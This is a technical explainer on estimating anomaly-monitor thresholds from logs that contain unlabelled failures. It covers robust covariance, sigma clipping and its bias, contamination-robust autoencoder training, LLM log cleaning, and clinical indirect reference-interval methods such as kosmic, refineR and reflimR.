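A monitor may compute several scores for each record, and a record can look ordinary on each score while the combination is odd. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate this with the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs with small brains for their size. The usual measure of oddness is the Mahalanobis distance, which is a record's distance from the mean, adjusted for the spread of each score and the correlations between scores. The dinosaurs inflate the estimated spread in their own direction so much that their distances look unremarkable, which is a two-dimensional case of masking.

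The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is a robust alternative. The engineer chooses a number h, between half of the records and all of them, and a program looks for the h records that cluster most tightly, meaning those whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This matrix contains each score's variance and how each pair of scores varies together. The mean of those h records becomes the centre, and their covariance matrix, multiplied by a factor that corrects for having picked the tightest records, becomes the spread. The program then uses these estimates to compute a distance for every record, including those outside the cluster, and the dinosaurs' distances are noticeably larger than the rest.

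Checking every possible set of h records would take far too long. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, describe a fast method that starts from many small random sets. From each one it computes a centre and spread, takes the h nearest records, and repeats these steps. The determinant never rises from one round to the next, and the program keeps the best result. In their example of 59 wines with 13 chemical measurements each, the robust distances clearly separate seven wines, while the ordinary distances flag none. (Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five records per score, which would be at least 66 wines.)

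The MCD also works on a single score, where it has an advantage over the median because the tightest half of the log need not lie in the middle. In the running example, that half lies in the middle of the working records, so the centre stays at 10. The spread is still slightly too large, because the correction factor assumes that all the records are good. With h at half of the log, a threshold at the centre plus three times the spread is 16.3 when 5 per cent of the records are failures and 17.7 when 20 per cent are. With 20 per cent failures, this threshold detects 87 per cent of them, compared with 70 per cent for the median and MAD.

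A larger h makes the estimates more precise but less robust. With h at half of the records, the breakdown point is close to one half, but Hubert and colleagues give the variance estimates an efficiency of only 6 per cent for two scores and 20.5 per cent for ten. Raising h to three quarters increases the efficiency to 26.2 and 45.9 per cent but halves the breakdown point. Recomputing the estimates once from all records within a cut-off distance works better, because it raises the efficiency at h = n/2 to 45.5 and 82 per cent without lowering the breakdown point. With h at three quarters and the same recomputation, *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) reports an efficiency between about 60 and 90 per cent, depending on the number of scores.

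### From the spread to the threshold

A robust estimate protects the centre and the spread from bad records, but the threshold also depends on how many spreads the engineer adds to the centre. Adding three gives a false-alarm rate of 0.135 per cent only if the working scores follow a normal distribution. The median and the MAD describe the middle of the log and provide almost no information about the top tenth of a per cent of scores.

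Suppose the working scores are spread evenly between 7.3 and 12.7. Their median is 10 and their scaled MAD is 2, just as in the normal example, so the limit is again 16. No working record scores above 12.7, so lowering the threshold to 12.7 would cause no false alarms and would let the monitor catch failures that score 13 or 15. If the working scores instead had a heavy tail, the same limit of 16 would cause too many false alarms.

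The factor 1.4826 also assumes that the data are normally distributed. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) cites a replacement for other distributions, one divided by the distribution's 75th percentile, but an engineer can use it only if they know the distribution's shape. Tukey's boxplot rule, which flags values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles, assumes symmetry, and Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that it typically flags many ordinary records when the data are skewed. They mention a version that adjusts for skewness.

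For several scores, the usual cut-off on the robust distance comes from the chi-square distribution and again assumes normal data. For two scores it is 2.72, which 2.5 per cent of working records would exceed. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.135 per cent would require a cut-off of 3.64. Hubert and colleagues add that the usual cut-off often flags too many records, and that the F-distribution gives a better approximation for small samples.

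Park and colleagues acknowledge that their robust charts rely on the data being normally distributed, although the true distribution is almost always unknown. Engineers sometimes transform skewed data to look normal, but Park and colleagues cite work on the dangers of doing so.

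## Does it work to remove the extreme records and estimate again?

Removing the extreme records and estimating again works well as long as the first limit catches a fair number of the failures. When 5 per cent of the log in the running example are failures, it lowers the limit from 19.4 to just under 16 and raises the detection rate from 62 to 98 per cent. When 20 per cent are failures, it barely helps unless the engineer starts from the median and the MAD. Each round also removes some working records, which makes the final limit too low. This error is small if the engineer removes records beyond three standard deviations. It is large if the cutoff is two, but it can be corrected when the scores are normally distributed.

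### How the limit settles

Statisticians call the procedure iterative truncation, and astronomers know it as sigma clipping. It has three steps:

1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the records.
2. Drop every record more than k standard deviations from the mean.
3. Repeat with the remaining records until a round drops nothing.

The table uses the running example, with 950 working and 50 failing records and k = 3. The numbers are averages, so results from a single log would differ a little.

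| Round | Failing records still included | Mean | Standard deviation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10.50 | 2.96 | 19.37 |
| 2 | 19 | 10.16 | 2.27 | 16.97 |
| 3 | 3 | 10.02 | 2.02 | 16.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.01 | 1.98 | 15.96 |
| Final | 1 | 10.01 | 1.98 | 15.94 |

The first limit catches 31 of the 50 failing records. Removing them lowers the standard deviation, and the next limit catches 16 more. One failing record is never removed because its score is about 15, which a working record could also have.

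With 10 per cent failures, the first limit is 21.8 and catches only 18 of 100 failing records, but removing the extreme records and estimating again still lowers it. The limit falls to 20.5, 19.2 and 17.7 and settles at about 16.0, where it detects 98 per cent of failures. The median and MAD alone gave a limit of 17.1, which detected 92 per cent.

### Why the final limit is too low

Even a clean log has records beyond k standard deviations. Dropping them makes the standard deviation smaller, so the next round drops more.

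Suppose the working scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a round keeps only those within cσ of the mean. Let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. The share of records that remain is 2Φ(c) − 1. Integrating x²φ(x) by parts from −c to c gives (2Φ(c) − 1) − 2cφ(c), and dividing this by the remaining share gives their variance as a fraction of σ²:

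v(c) = 1 − 2cφ(c) / (2Φ(c) − 1)

The next round cuts at k times the new standard deviation, which is k√v(c) × σ. The procedure stops changing when the new cut equals the old one:

c = k√v(c)

For k = 2, the cut moves from 2σ to 1.76σ, 1.64σ and 1.58σ and settles at 1.45σ, which is twice the standard deviation of the remaining records (0.726σ). The final limits flag 14.7 per cent of working records instead of 4.6 per cent. Half of these lie above the upper limit, the only one that matters in the running example.

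| k | Final cut | Working records above the upper limit | Share intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45σ | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 2.34σ | 0.96% | 0.62% |
| 3 | 2.95σ | 0.16% | 0.135% |

When k is at most √3 (about 1.73), the equation has no positive solution, so the limits keep moving toward the mean until only a small group of records is left.

To correct the bias, the engineer divides the standard deviation by √v(k) in every round after the first, which multiplies it by 1.137 for k = 2 and 1.014 for k = 3. On clean normal data, the cut then settles at the intended kσ.

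The correction also lets the engineer use different multipliers to remove records and to set the threshold. In the running example, removing records beyond two corrected standard deviations leaves almost no failures and gives a mean of 10.0 and a standard deviation of 2.00. Adding three standard deviations to the mean gives a threshold of 16.0, the same as the threshold calculated from the working records alone.

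The correction is wrong for other distributions. If the working scores were spread evenly between 7.3 and 12.7, their standard deviation would be 1.56 and none would lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. The procedure would remove nothing, but the correction would still raise the estimate by 14 per cent.

The procedure also cannot distinguish a failure from a rare but healthy record. On the shopping site, it would drop the harmless marketing-campaign batches that score 18, so the monitor would raise an alert at the next campaign.

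### When masking stops the procedure

If a fifth of the log consists of failures centred on 40, the first limit is 52.5 and no record lies above it, so the procedure stops without removing anything. If the failures are centred on 20, the first limit is 25.4 and on average fewer than one of the 200 failing records lies above it, so the limit hardly moves. A log may therefore still contain many failures even when the procedure removes nothing.

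With a limit at three standard deviations, even extreme failures can stay within the limit once they make up more than a tenth of the records. For a limit at k standard deviations, that fraction is 1/(1 + k²), which is a fifth for k = 2. Removing records beyond two standard deviations therefore tolerates more contamination, but it makes the correction more important.

A better remedy is to start from the median and the MAD. With 20 per cent failures, the first limit is then 18.9, low enough to remove practically all failures centred on 40 in one round. For failures centred on 20, the next limits are 16.7 and 16.1 if the engineer uses the median and MAD in every round. Switching to the mean and standard deviation after the first round is riskier, because the second limit is then 18.8 and the procedure takes about ten rounds to reach 16.1.

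When 30 per cent of the records are failures, repeating the removal with the median and MAD also lowers the limit from 22.2 to 16.1. At 40 per cent, no failure lies above the first robust limit, so the procedure stops.

### Removing a fixed share

An engineer can instead guess what share of the records are failures and remove that share of the log, starting with the highest values. The threshold is then the mean plus three standard deviations of the remaining records. The table shows the results for the running example, where the true failure share is 5 per cent.

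| Share removed | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.4 | 62% | under 0.001% |
| 2% | 17.7 | 87% | 0.006% |
| 5% | 16.0 | 98% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 15.2 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 14.2 | 99.8% | 1.8% |

An engineer who removes too few records will detect fewer failures, while removing too many cuts off the upper end of the working scores and causes false alarms. A site with a thousand batches a day would get about 18 false alarms a day after removing 20 per cent of the records, compared with one or two after removing the right share.

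When the monitor's score comes from a model trained on the log, failures in the log damage the score as well as the threshold. A common example is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score, since the network should do badly on records unlike those it trained on. If the training log contains failures, the network learns to reconstruct them too, and their scores fall.

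Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data*, note that earlier methods typically assumed that 10 per cent of records were failures. They tested this assumption on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by treating one digit as normal and the others as failures. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

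With 20 per cent failures in the training data, an autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.813. Removing the top 10 per cent of records raised it to 0.834, and removing the top 20 per cent raised it to 0.849. On clean data, removing 20 per cent lowered the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.920. The drop was larger for an autoencoder with an added memory component, from 0.928 to 0.882.

Lee and colleagues also found that removing 5 to 10 percentage points more records than the true share of failures usually improved the AUROC, because some failures score no higher than normal records. This finding does not apply to the threshold, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and stays the same even if the threshold is far too low. An engineer could train the detector on a heavily cleaned log, but should not set the threshold from the scores of the records left after the cleaning.

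### Letting the scores decide

Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, uses the scores themselves to choose what share of records to remove. It uses two cut-offs. The upper one follows the modified z-score rule and is 3.5 scaled MADs above the median. To find the lower one, the method fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the scores, one for normal records and one for failures, and finds the score between their centres where the two densities are equal. The lower cut-off is the higher of this score and the mean of the normal group plus 2.5 standard deviations. The second value is a safeguard because, on an almost clean log, the mixture may split the normal records into two groups and put the crossing point among them.

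In the running example, the upper cut-off would be 17.6, and the lower one would be 15 if the program fitted the mixture perfectly. Training would skip about 44 failing records above 17.6 and give a tenth of the normal weight to the records between the cut-offs, about five failing and six working. It starts with the upper cut-off alone and adds the lower one after 15 passes through the data, when the network's scores are more reliable.

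With the plain autoencoder, the method scored 0.850 on contaminated MNIST, almost the same as removing a fixed 20 per cent. On clean data it scored 0.929, a smaller loss than with the fixed 20 per cent. The modified z-score rule alone scored 0.819 on the contaminated images. Lee and colleagues also tested thirty tabular data sets with 20 per cent failures, which they made by adding noise to real failures. With the plain autoencoder, the average AUROC was 0.562 without removal, 0.624 after removing a fixed 10 per cent, and 0.655 with the new method.

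The best competing method with that autoencoder was an estimator of the failure share that Lorenzo Perini, Paul-Christian Bürkner and Arto Klami published in 2023. It combines scores from several anomaly detectors and returns a probability distribution for the failure share. It scored 0.651, which is 0.004 below the new method. The 0.041 improvement claimed in the abstract matches the new method's lead over this estimator for only one of the three detectors tested.

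Estimating the share from one set of scores is difficult if the scores separate the two groups poorly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FlexUOD*, call the problem ill-posed without knowing how good the scores are. Their estimator compares two rankings of the same images. A neural network first turns each image into a long list of numbers, or vector. The first ranking uses each vector's distance from the average vector. For the second, a program picks out suspected outliers, subtracts their average from every vector, scales the resulting vectors to the same length and ranks the images again.

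The second ranking is good only if the suspects include many real outliers, so the two rankings agree more closely as the share of outliers grows. In the experiments, the rank correlation between them rose almost in line with the true share, and Liu and colleagues use this correlation as their estimate of the share. In an example with 5 per cent outliers, their estimate was 5.7 per cent, while two older estimators gave 15.2 and 29.4. In another with 30 per cent, their estimate was 29.1, and the older ones gave 15.9 and 12.4.

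Liu and colleagues used the estimated share of outliers to decide how many images to flag in four image collections. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are outliers with the share of outliers that are flagged. FlexUOD scored between 0.645 and 0.687, and the best rival on each collection scored 0.012 to 0.044 lower. A better estimate of the share therefore only modestly improved decisions about individual images.

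The link between the correlation and the share was observed in image vectors, and there is no proof that it holds elsewhere. It cannot help a monitor that logs a single number per record, because scaling single numbers to the same length turns each one into plus or minus one, which leaves almost nothing to rank.

### Retraining the detector after each removal

When the score comes from a trained model, an engineer can remove the highest-scoring records, retrain the model on the rest and score the log again. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach, called SRR, with a plain autoencoder and several alternatives on machine-health data. All the methods in the table below used the same simple autoencoder, so the differences in their results come mainly from how they treated suspected failures.

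WIRACAD keeps every record but gives those with large reconstruction errors less weight in the next round. *Anomaly Detection under Contaminated Data* (2025) introduced it for machines that wear out gradually, where no clear line separates healthy records from failing ones. Kim, Yu and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2023), partly because a removal method that misjudges a record introduces a new error. In their scheme, all records start with a weight of 1. After each round, a record with the median anomaly score gets a weight of one half, with weights closer to 0 for higher scores and closer to 1 for lower ones.

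USDR scores records without repeated rounds of removal and estimation. In *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber (2024) train many models on overlapping stretches of the log. For each record, they subtract its average error under the models that trained on it from its average error under the models that did not. The difference is small for a healthy record, because it resembles many others, and larger for an unusual record, which is much harder to reconstruct for a model that did not train on it. Each model trains on a continuous stretch of time, so its training data can exclude an entire burst of similar failures. Ulmer and colleagues deliberately leave open how large the difference must be to justify removing a record, so an engineer still has to choose a cut-off.

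Donné and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alerts that are correct as the threshold moves from strict to loose.

| Data | Plain autoencoder | SRR (removal) | WIRACAD (reweighting) | USDR (subsets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship propulsion, gradual decay | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Scania trucks, air-pressure failures | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
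| Servers, sudden faults | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Removing the extreme records improved results for the trucks and servers, where failures are separate events, but worsened them for the ship engines, which decay gradually. The plain autoencoder, SRR and WIRACAD all average 0.55 across the three data sets. On a fourth data set, of bearings run until they broke, Donné and colleagues checked whether each method's score kept rising as the bearing wore out. SRR and WIRACAD did better than the plain autoencoder in two of the three groups and worse in the third.

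Even these results are optimistic for an engineer without labels, because Donné and colleagues used labelled records to choose each method's settings. Those settings include the share of records that SRR removes, which the engineer would have to guess. Three of the researchers had also helped to develop WIRACAD. Retraining also takes time. On the server data, the plain autoencoder took 42 seconds, SRR took 156 and WIRACAD took 607.

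A second experiment raised the failure share in the training data by deleting healthy records. When the share in the truck data rose from 1.7 to 46 per cent, the plain autoencoder's result fell by 55 per cent, while SRR's rose by 8.5 per cent. This is the best evidence in the comparison for repeated removal. On the server data, where the share rose from 4.5 to 61 per cent, the results fell by 29 per cent for the plain autoencoder and 25 per cent for SRR. Part of any decline may come from the smaller training sets, since the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the higher failure share.

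The damage also varied between servers with similar shares of failures. For the autoencoder, it tended to be greater where the failures were unlike one another, although the correlation was only 0.40. Donné and colleagues suggest that scattered failures may distort more of what the network learns about normal records than tightly clustered failures do.

None of these measures shows whether a threshold would produce the intended number of false alarms. Retraining probably makes that number harder to achieve. The healthy records that remain after every round are the ones the model reconstructs best, and the model has also trained on them, so new healthy records are likely to score higher. A threshold set from the remaining records' scores would then be too low.

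### Cleaning text logs with a language model

A program can also assess records by their content instead of their score. In *LogPurge*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the language model GPT-4o to do this for the text logs of computer systems. They cut each log into 60-second sequences, group similar sequences and have the model classify a few typical examples from each group. If it classifies a group as heavily contaminated, they drop the whole group.

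The procedure then trains a small detector on the remaining data and tests it on a labelled validation set. GPT-4o uses the detector's mistakes to write rules about the system, such as which error messages indicate a real fault, and judges the groups again with these rules. When the selection stops changing, the procedure splits the remaining groups into smaller ones and checks those too.

Zhang and colleagues tested LogPurge on two public logs, BGL and Liberty, and one from an internet provider. Purity is the share of kept sequences that are normal, and retention is the share of normal sequences that are kept. F1 is the score of a detector trained on the kept sequences.

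| Log | Purity | Retention | F1 after cleaning | Best F1 without cleaning | F1 with perfectly clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 97.2% | 83.1% | 78.6 | 63.3 | 93.8 |
| Liberty | 99.6% | 92.4% | 90.7 | 29.7 | 98.5 |
| Internet provider | 99.5% | 71.7% | 71.0 | 5.5 | 99.3 |

(The column without cleaning shows the best result from three small detectors.) Pluto, an older cleaning method, reached a higher purity on BGL, 98.7 per cent, but kept only 40 per cent of the normal sequences, and detectors trained on its output scored 63.3. Removing too many normal sequences can therefore cancel the benefit of removing the failures.

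According to its abstract, LogPurge removes 98.74 per cent of anomalies, but that number is the average purity. For BGL, the purity and retention imply that it removed about 85 per cent of the anomalies, if 14 per cent of the sequences were anomalous at the start. Another table in the paper gives a starting share of 7 per cent, which would lower the share removed to 69 per cent.

Once the log is clean, the small detector takes about 0.01 seconds per sequence, while GPT-4o takes 11.4 seconds. Judging sequences by content also avoids the bias of removing the highest scores, but it can still be biased because language models tend to treat unusual wording as a fault. The normal sequences that LogPurge wrongly removes may well be the unusual ones, which a monitor needs to learn what is harmless.

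The method also depends on labels, because its rules come from mistakes on a labelled validation set, which contained a fifth of all sequences. When Zhang and colleagues left the rules out, the F1 score on the Liberty dataset fell from 90.7 to 76.1.

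## Can the normal range be estimated without sorting the records?

The normal range can be estimated from unsorted records if part of the score range contains almost no failures and the working scores follow a known type of curve. Clinical laboratories face the same problem, because their databases mix the results of healthy and ill patients, and they have developed methods to estimate the healthy range from the mixture. In the running example, fitting a normal curve to the middle of the log gives a threshold of about 16, whether 5 or 20 per cent of the records are failures. Fitting the wrong type of curve to the same records gives about 18. No test of the laboratory methods on an AI system's log appears to have been published.

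### Direct and indirect reference intervals

Doctors compare a blood test result with a reference interval, which usually contains the middle 95 per cent of healthy people's results. In a direct study, the laboratory recruits healthy volunteers and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their results. The minimum in the official guideline is 120 people, which leaves only three results beyond each limit, so the limits are imprecise. Recruiting volunteers is also expensive and raises ethical problems when they are children.

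An indirect study uses results the laboratory already has. These are far more numerous and come from the same kinds of patients and the same instruments as future results. But nobody has marked which belong to healthy people, so the database has the same problem as a log that contains unlabeled failures.

Some studies also examine AI scores directly. *DANTE* (2026) describes an anomaly detector for LIGO, an observatory that measures gravitational waves. The detector's threshold was the 99th percentile of the scores of 150,000 vetted data segments without anomalies, about 50 days of observation. As *DANTE* notes, this fixes the share of alerts at 1 per cent in the vetted sample but does not by itself establish the false-alarm rate on new data. Few organisations could vet so many records, and the running example needs an even stricter threshold, which only one working record in 741 should exceed.

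### Why the middle of the data is enough

All the indirect methods look for a stretch of the data with almost no pathological results, fit a curve to it and extend the curve to the limits. A small calculation shows why this can work without knowing the failure share. The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola:

ln f(x) = constant − (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

If only some of the records are working, the density of working records is lower everywhere by the same factor. This changes the constant but not the position of the peak or the curvature. Three points on the parabola are therefore enough to find μ and σ. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the logarithms of the record counts in three narrow bins, centred on x₁, x₂ and x₃, with a distance h between neighbouring centres. Then

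σ² = h² / (2y₂ − y₁ − y₃)

μ = x₂ + σ²(y₃ − y₁) / (2h)

In the running example with 5 per cent failures, about 115 records score between 7.5 and 8.5, 188 between 9.5 and 10.5, and 115 between 11.5 and 12.5. Failing records almost never score that low. The formulas give a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.02, which is slightly too high because of the width of the bins. The resulting limit is 16.1. With 20 per cent failures, the counts fall to 97, 158 and 97, but the limit is still 16.1, compared with 18.9 from the median and the MAD.

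Robert Hoffmann in 1963 and C. G. Bhattacharya in 1967 published early indirect methods that assumed a normal distribution and required a person to pick the clean part of the data by eye. Newer programs automate that choice and allow skewed distributions.

### Two meanings of "normal"

The term "normal-reference limit" is ambiguous. In medicine, "normal" often means healthy, so the term can mean a reference limit, which bounds the range of healthy results or, for a monitor, of working records. In statistics, "normal" describes a particular bell-shaped distribution, so the term can also mean a Gaussian limit, which is calculated by assuming that distribution.

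Gaussian limits, set 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, can differ considerably from the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of healthy results. Zierk, Arzideh and colleagues (2020), in *Reference Interval Estimation from Mixed Distributions using Truncation Points*, simulate a test for thyroid-stimulating hormone with a healthy range from 0.25 to 4.0. The healthy results are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The Gaussian limits for these results would be −0.7 and 3.3. The lower limit is impossible because a concentration cannot be negative, and 4.5 per cent of healthy people would exceed the upper limit instead of 2.5 per cent.

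The usual remedy is to transform the results before fitting a normal curve. The Box–Cox transformation replaces each result x by

y = (x^λ − 1) / λ

or by ln x when λ is 0. With λ = 1 the shape stays the same, and with λ = 0 a log-normal distribution becomes normal. Values in between suit milder skewness. After fitting the curve, a program converts its limits back to the original units.

### How kosmic chooses its stretch

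Zierk and colleagues developed a program called kosmic, which searches for the best combination of a transformation, a normal curve and a truncation interval, the stretch of data used for the fit:

1. Choose λ and transform all the results. The program tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and then smaller steps around the best value.
2. Choose a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the normal curve. A standard optimisation routine improves them step by step.
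3. Choose a truncation interval. By default, its lower end lies between the 5th and 30th percentiles of the database and its upper end between the 70th and 95th. The program tries every combination.
4. Compare the curve with the results inside the interval, and keep the combination with the lowest cost.

The cost is

sup|D − F| / √n + p

Here D(x) is the share of transformed results up to x, F(x) is the same share under the fitted curve, and n is the number of results in the interval. The term sup|D − F| is the largest gap between the two, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Dividing it by √n favours longer intervals. The penalty p applies when the curve predicts more healthy results beyond the interval than the database contains. Extra results beyond the interval add no penalty, because they can come from ill patients.

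The method makes no assumption about the distribution of pathological results, but it needs an interval where they are negligible. If more than 30 per cent of the records in an AI log were failures with high scores, every interval the default settings allow would include some of those failures.

### How refineR and reflimR choose theirs

*refineR* (Ammer, Schützenmeister and colleagues, 2021) starts from the main peak of the data, defined as the peak with the largest area, even if another is taller. It draws a histogram of the results around this peak. For each combination of λ, μ, σ and the share of healthy results, it then calculates how many healthy results each bar should contain.

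The program fits the curve using only bars with roughly the expected count, so it does not need to cut the range at two points. The band of acceptable counts is asymmetric because ill patients can only add results to a bar. Ammer and colleagues also compare the curve with the data in the original units, since a small error on the transformed scale can become a large one when converted back.

Hoffmann, Klawitter and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Tool for the Rapid and Transparent Verification of Reference Intervals*, present a simpler and faster program, reflimR. It first decides between a normal and a log-normal distribution, using the skewness of the middle half of the data:

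(Q₁ + Q₃ − 2 × median) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles. If taking logarithms lowers this value by more than 0.05, the program assumes a log-normal distribution.

Next, reflimR uses the quartiles to predict where the middle 95 per cent of healthy results should lie and removes all results outside that range. It repeats this until there are no more results to remove, correcting for the healthy results lost in earlier rounds. Finally, it plots 39 quantiles of the remaining results against those of a normal distribution truncated in the same way. The points should form a straight line whose intercept is the mean and whose slope is the standard deviation.

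Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 simulated results. Of these, 80 per cent are healthy, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the rest are too low or too high. The first round leaves 859 results and the last leaves 828. The final cut-offs are 80 and 120, almost exactly the true limits.

### How accurate the limits are in simulations

Zierk and colleagues tested kosmic on three simulated blood tests with 10,000 to 50,000 results each, of which 0 to 30 per cent were abnormal. They repeated each set-up 100 times. For haemoglobin, with a true range of 12 to 16 grams per decilitre, 74 per cent of the estimated limits were within 0.2 of the correct value. The largest errors occurred when the abnormal results were centred on one of the true limits and made up at least 20 per cent of the data. Zierk and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the abnormal share below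 20 per cent.

Upper limits were less reliable than lower ones, which is a disadvantage for a monitor that alerts on high scores. A large healthy group that overlaps a smaller group with higher values looks like a single distribution with a long right tail. Because kosmic allows the healthy group to have that shape, it may count some abnormal results as part of the healthy tail.

Ammer and colleagues compared refineR with kosmic and with simulated direct studies on six blood tests. Each direct study drew 120 or 400 results from the healthy distribution alone, as if every volunteer were healthy. The indirect methods, refineR and kosmic, used data sets in which up to 60 per cent of the results were abnormal. The table gives the average error of the estimated limits as a percentage of the true values.

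| Blood test | Direct, 120 people | Direct, 400 people | kosmic | refineR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Free thyroxine | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Creatinine | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Alkaline phosphatase | 5.5 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| Gamma-glutamyltransferase (GGT) | 7.6 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| TSH | 13.2 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Average | 5.6 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

Most of refineR's advantage over the study of 120 people comes from skewed tests such as TSH, where a few high results determine the upper percentile. For haemoglobin, whose distribution is nearly symmetric, 120 healthy volunteers gave better limits than either program. The direct study of 400 people also had more limits within the error that laboratories accept, 90.1 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent for refineR.

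The six developers of refineR, some of whom work for the diagnostics company Roche, later built a larger benchmark, *RIbench* (2022). It covers ten blood tests and contains 5,760 simulated data sets, according to R-universe's *RIbench 1.0.2*. Most modern indirect methods matched or beat a direct study of 120 people when the data contained at least 5,000 results and at most 20 per cent were pathological.

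The simulations probably overstate the accuracy of kosmic and refineR, because the healthy results came from the same family of curves that the programs fit. The reported errors are for the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. A monitor with a limit at the 97.5th percentile would raise 25 false alarms per thousand working batches, so an engineer would have to set the limit much further out on the fitted curve, where an error in its shape matters more.

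### What studies of real databases found in 2026

Nobody knows the true limits for real patients, so researchers mostly check whether different methods agree. Deniz and Demirelce (2026), in *Verification of reference intervals for routine biochemical tests using the reflimR*, applied five indirect methods to 694,869 results from an Istanbul hospital. The methods mostly agreed on the 19 blood tests but differed clearly on three. In men, reflimR's upper limits were higher than kosmic's by 18.5 per cent for GGT and 20.7 per cent for bilirubin.

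Yıldız, Arslan and Köseoğlu (2026), in *Indirect estimation of serum enzymes reference intervals in adults*, found that reflimR and refineR agreed on 23 of 26 limits, where agreement meant overlapping tolerance ranges. But reflimR gave the higher value for all 13 upper limits. For GGT in women, its upper limit was 31.9 units per litre, compared with 24.3 from refineR. Yıldız and colleagues suggest that reflimR's intervals may be wider because it chooses only between a normal and a log-normal distribution.

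Agreement between methods does not prove they are right. In *Intact Parathyroid Hormone Reference Intervals*, Meyer, Müller and colleagues (2026) applied three indirect methods to 29,551 parathyroid hormone results from a Norwegian hospital. Doctors often repeat this test in patients they are treating, so the database contained many pathological results. With all three methods, the upper limit was highest on the full data and much lower when the researchers kept only patients with a single result in four years.

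Removing repeat patients worked better than the other filters tested. Leaving out intensive care, oncology and other high-risk wards had only a modest effect, and once the repeat patients were gone, removing people with abnormal results on related blood tests changed little. However, removing both the repeat patients and the high-risk wards left only about a quarter of the data. For albumin, a blood protein, the filters hardly changed the indirect limits, probably because healthy results form a clear central peak.

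As the filters became stricter, the indirect limits for parathyroid hormone came closer to the ordinary percentiles of the remaining results. Meyer and colleagues take this as a sign that few ill patients were left. The final limits were similar to those of most other recent studies but well above the value supplied by Abbott, which makes the test and employs some of the researchers.

If the log records which batches staff re-ran or investigated for reasons other than a high score, an engineer could copy the filter by leaving those batches out.

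A log may also contain too many failures for any filter to help. According to *Calculation of reference intervals using an indirect approach from laboratory database*, methods like refineR are unreliable for tests that doctors order only when they suspect a disease. They would also be unreliable for a log that contains only cases that users escalated.

### When the method finds 16, and when it does not

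In the running example, an indirect method that fits the right curve should come close to 16, but choosing the curve is harder. Each row of the table below shows the result of fitting a different curve to the working scores, using only their 25th and 75th percentiles. The detection rate is for failures centred on 20.

| Assumed curve | 97.5th percentile | 99.865th percentile | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
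| Normal (λ = 1) | 13.9 | 16.0 | 98% |
| Box–Cox with λ = 0.5 | 14.3 | 16.9 | 94% |
| Log-normal (λ = 0) | 14.7 | 18.1 | 83% |

The medians of the three curves are 10.0, 9.95 and 9.91, so the middle of the log hardly distinguishes between them. At the 99.865th percentile, the curves are more than two points apart. A longer stretch would help tell them apart but might include failures. reflimR's rule would select the wrong curve here, because taking logarithms lowers the skewness of the working scores by about 0.07, more than the 0.05 that the rule allows.

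Failures that overlap the working scores also raise the limit. If a fifth of the log consists of failures centred on 13, the calculation with three bins gives a limit of 17.0. This makes little difference to detecting those failures, since even a limit of 16 would detect only 7 per cent of them. But it lowers the detection rate for later failures centred on 20 from 98 to 93 per cent. Once failures centred on 20 make up more than half of the log, they form the largest peak, and a method that relies on that peak puts the limit at 26.

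When a system has several operating modes, no amount of log data can show whether a group of unusual scores comes from failures or from a healthy mode. Suppose that a fifth of the batches on the shopping site score around 20 because they come from overnight customers, for whom the model works well. The log is then identical to one with 20 per cent failures, so the threshold is again 16, and the monitor raises an alert on 98 per cent of healthy overnight batches. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) makes the broader point that, if the contamination can take any form, contaminated data alone cannot in general show how many clean records a limit would cover.

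Treating the largest group as normal can also fail. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (2026) describes fitting a mixture of up to three normal distributions to a patient's earlier results. The patient's personal reference interval is then the mean of the largest group plus or minus two standard deviations. On the shopping site, this method would treat daytime traffic as normal and overnight traffic as suspicious.

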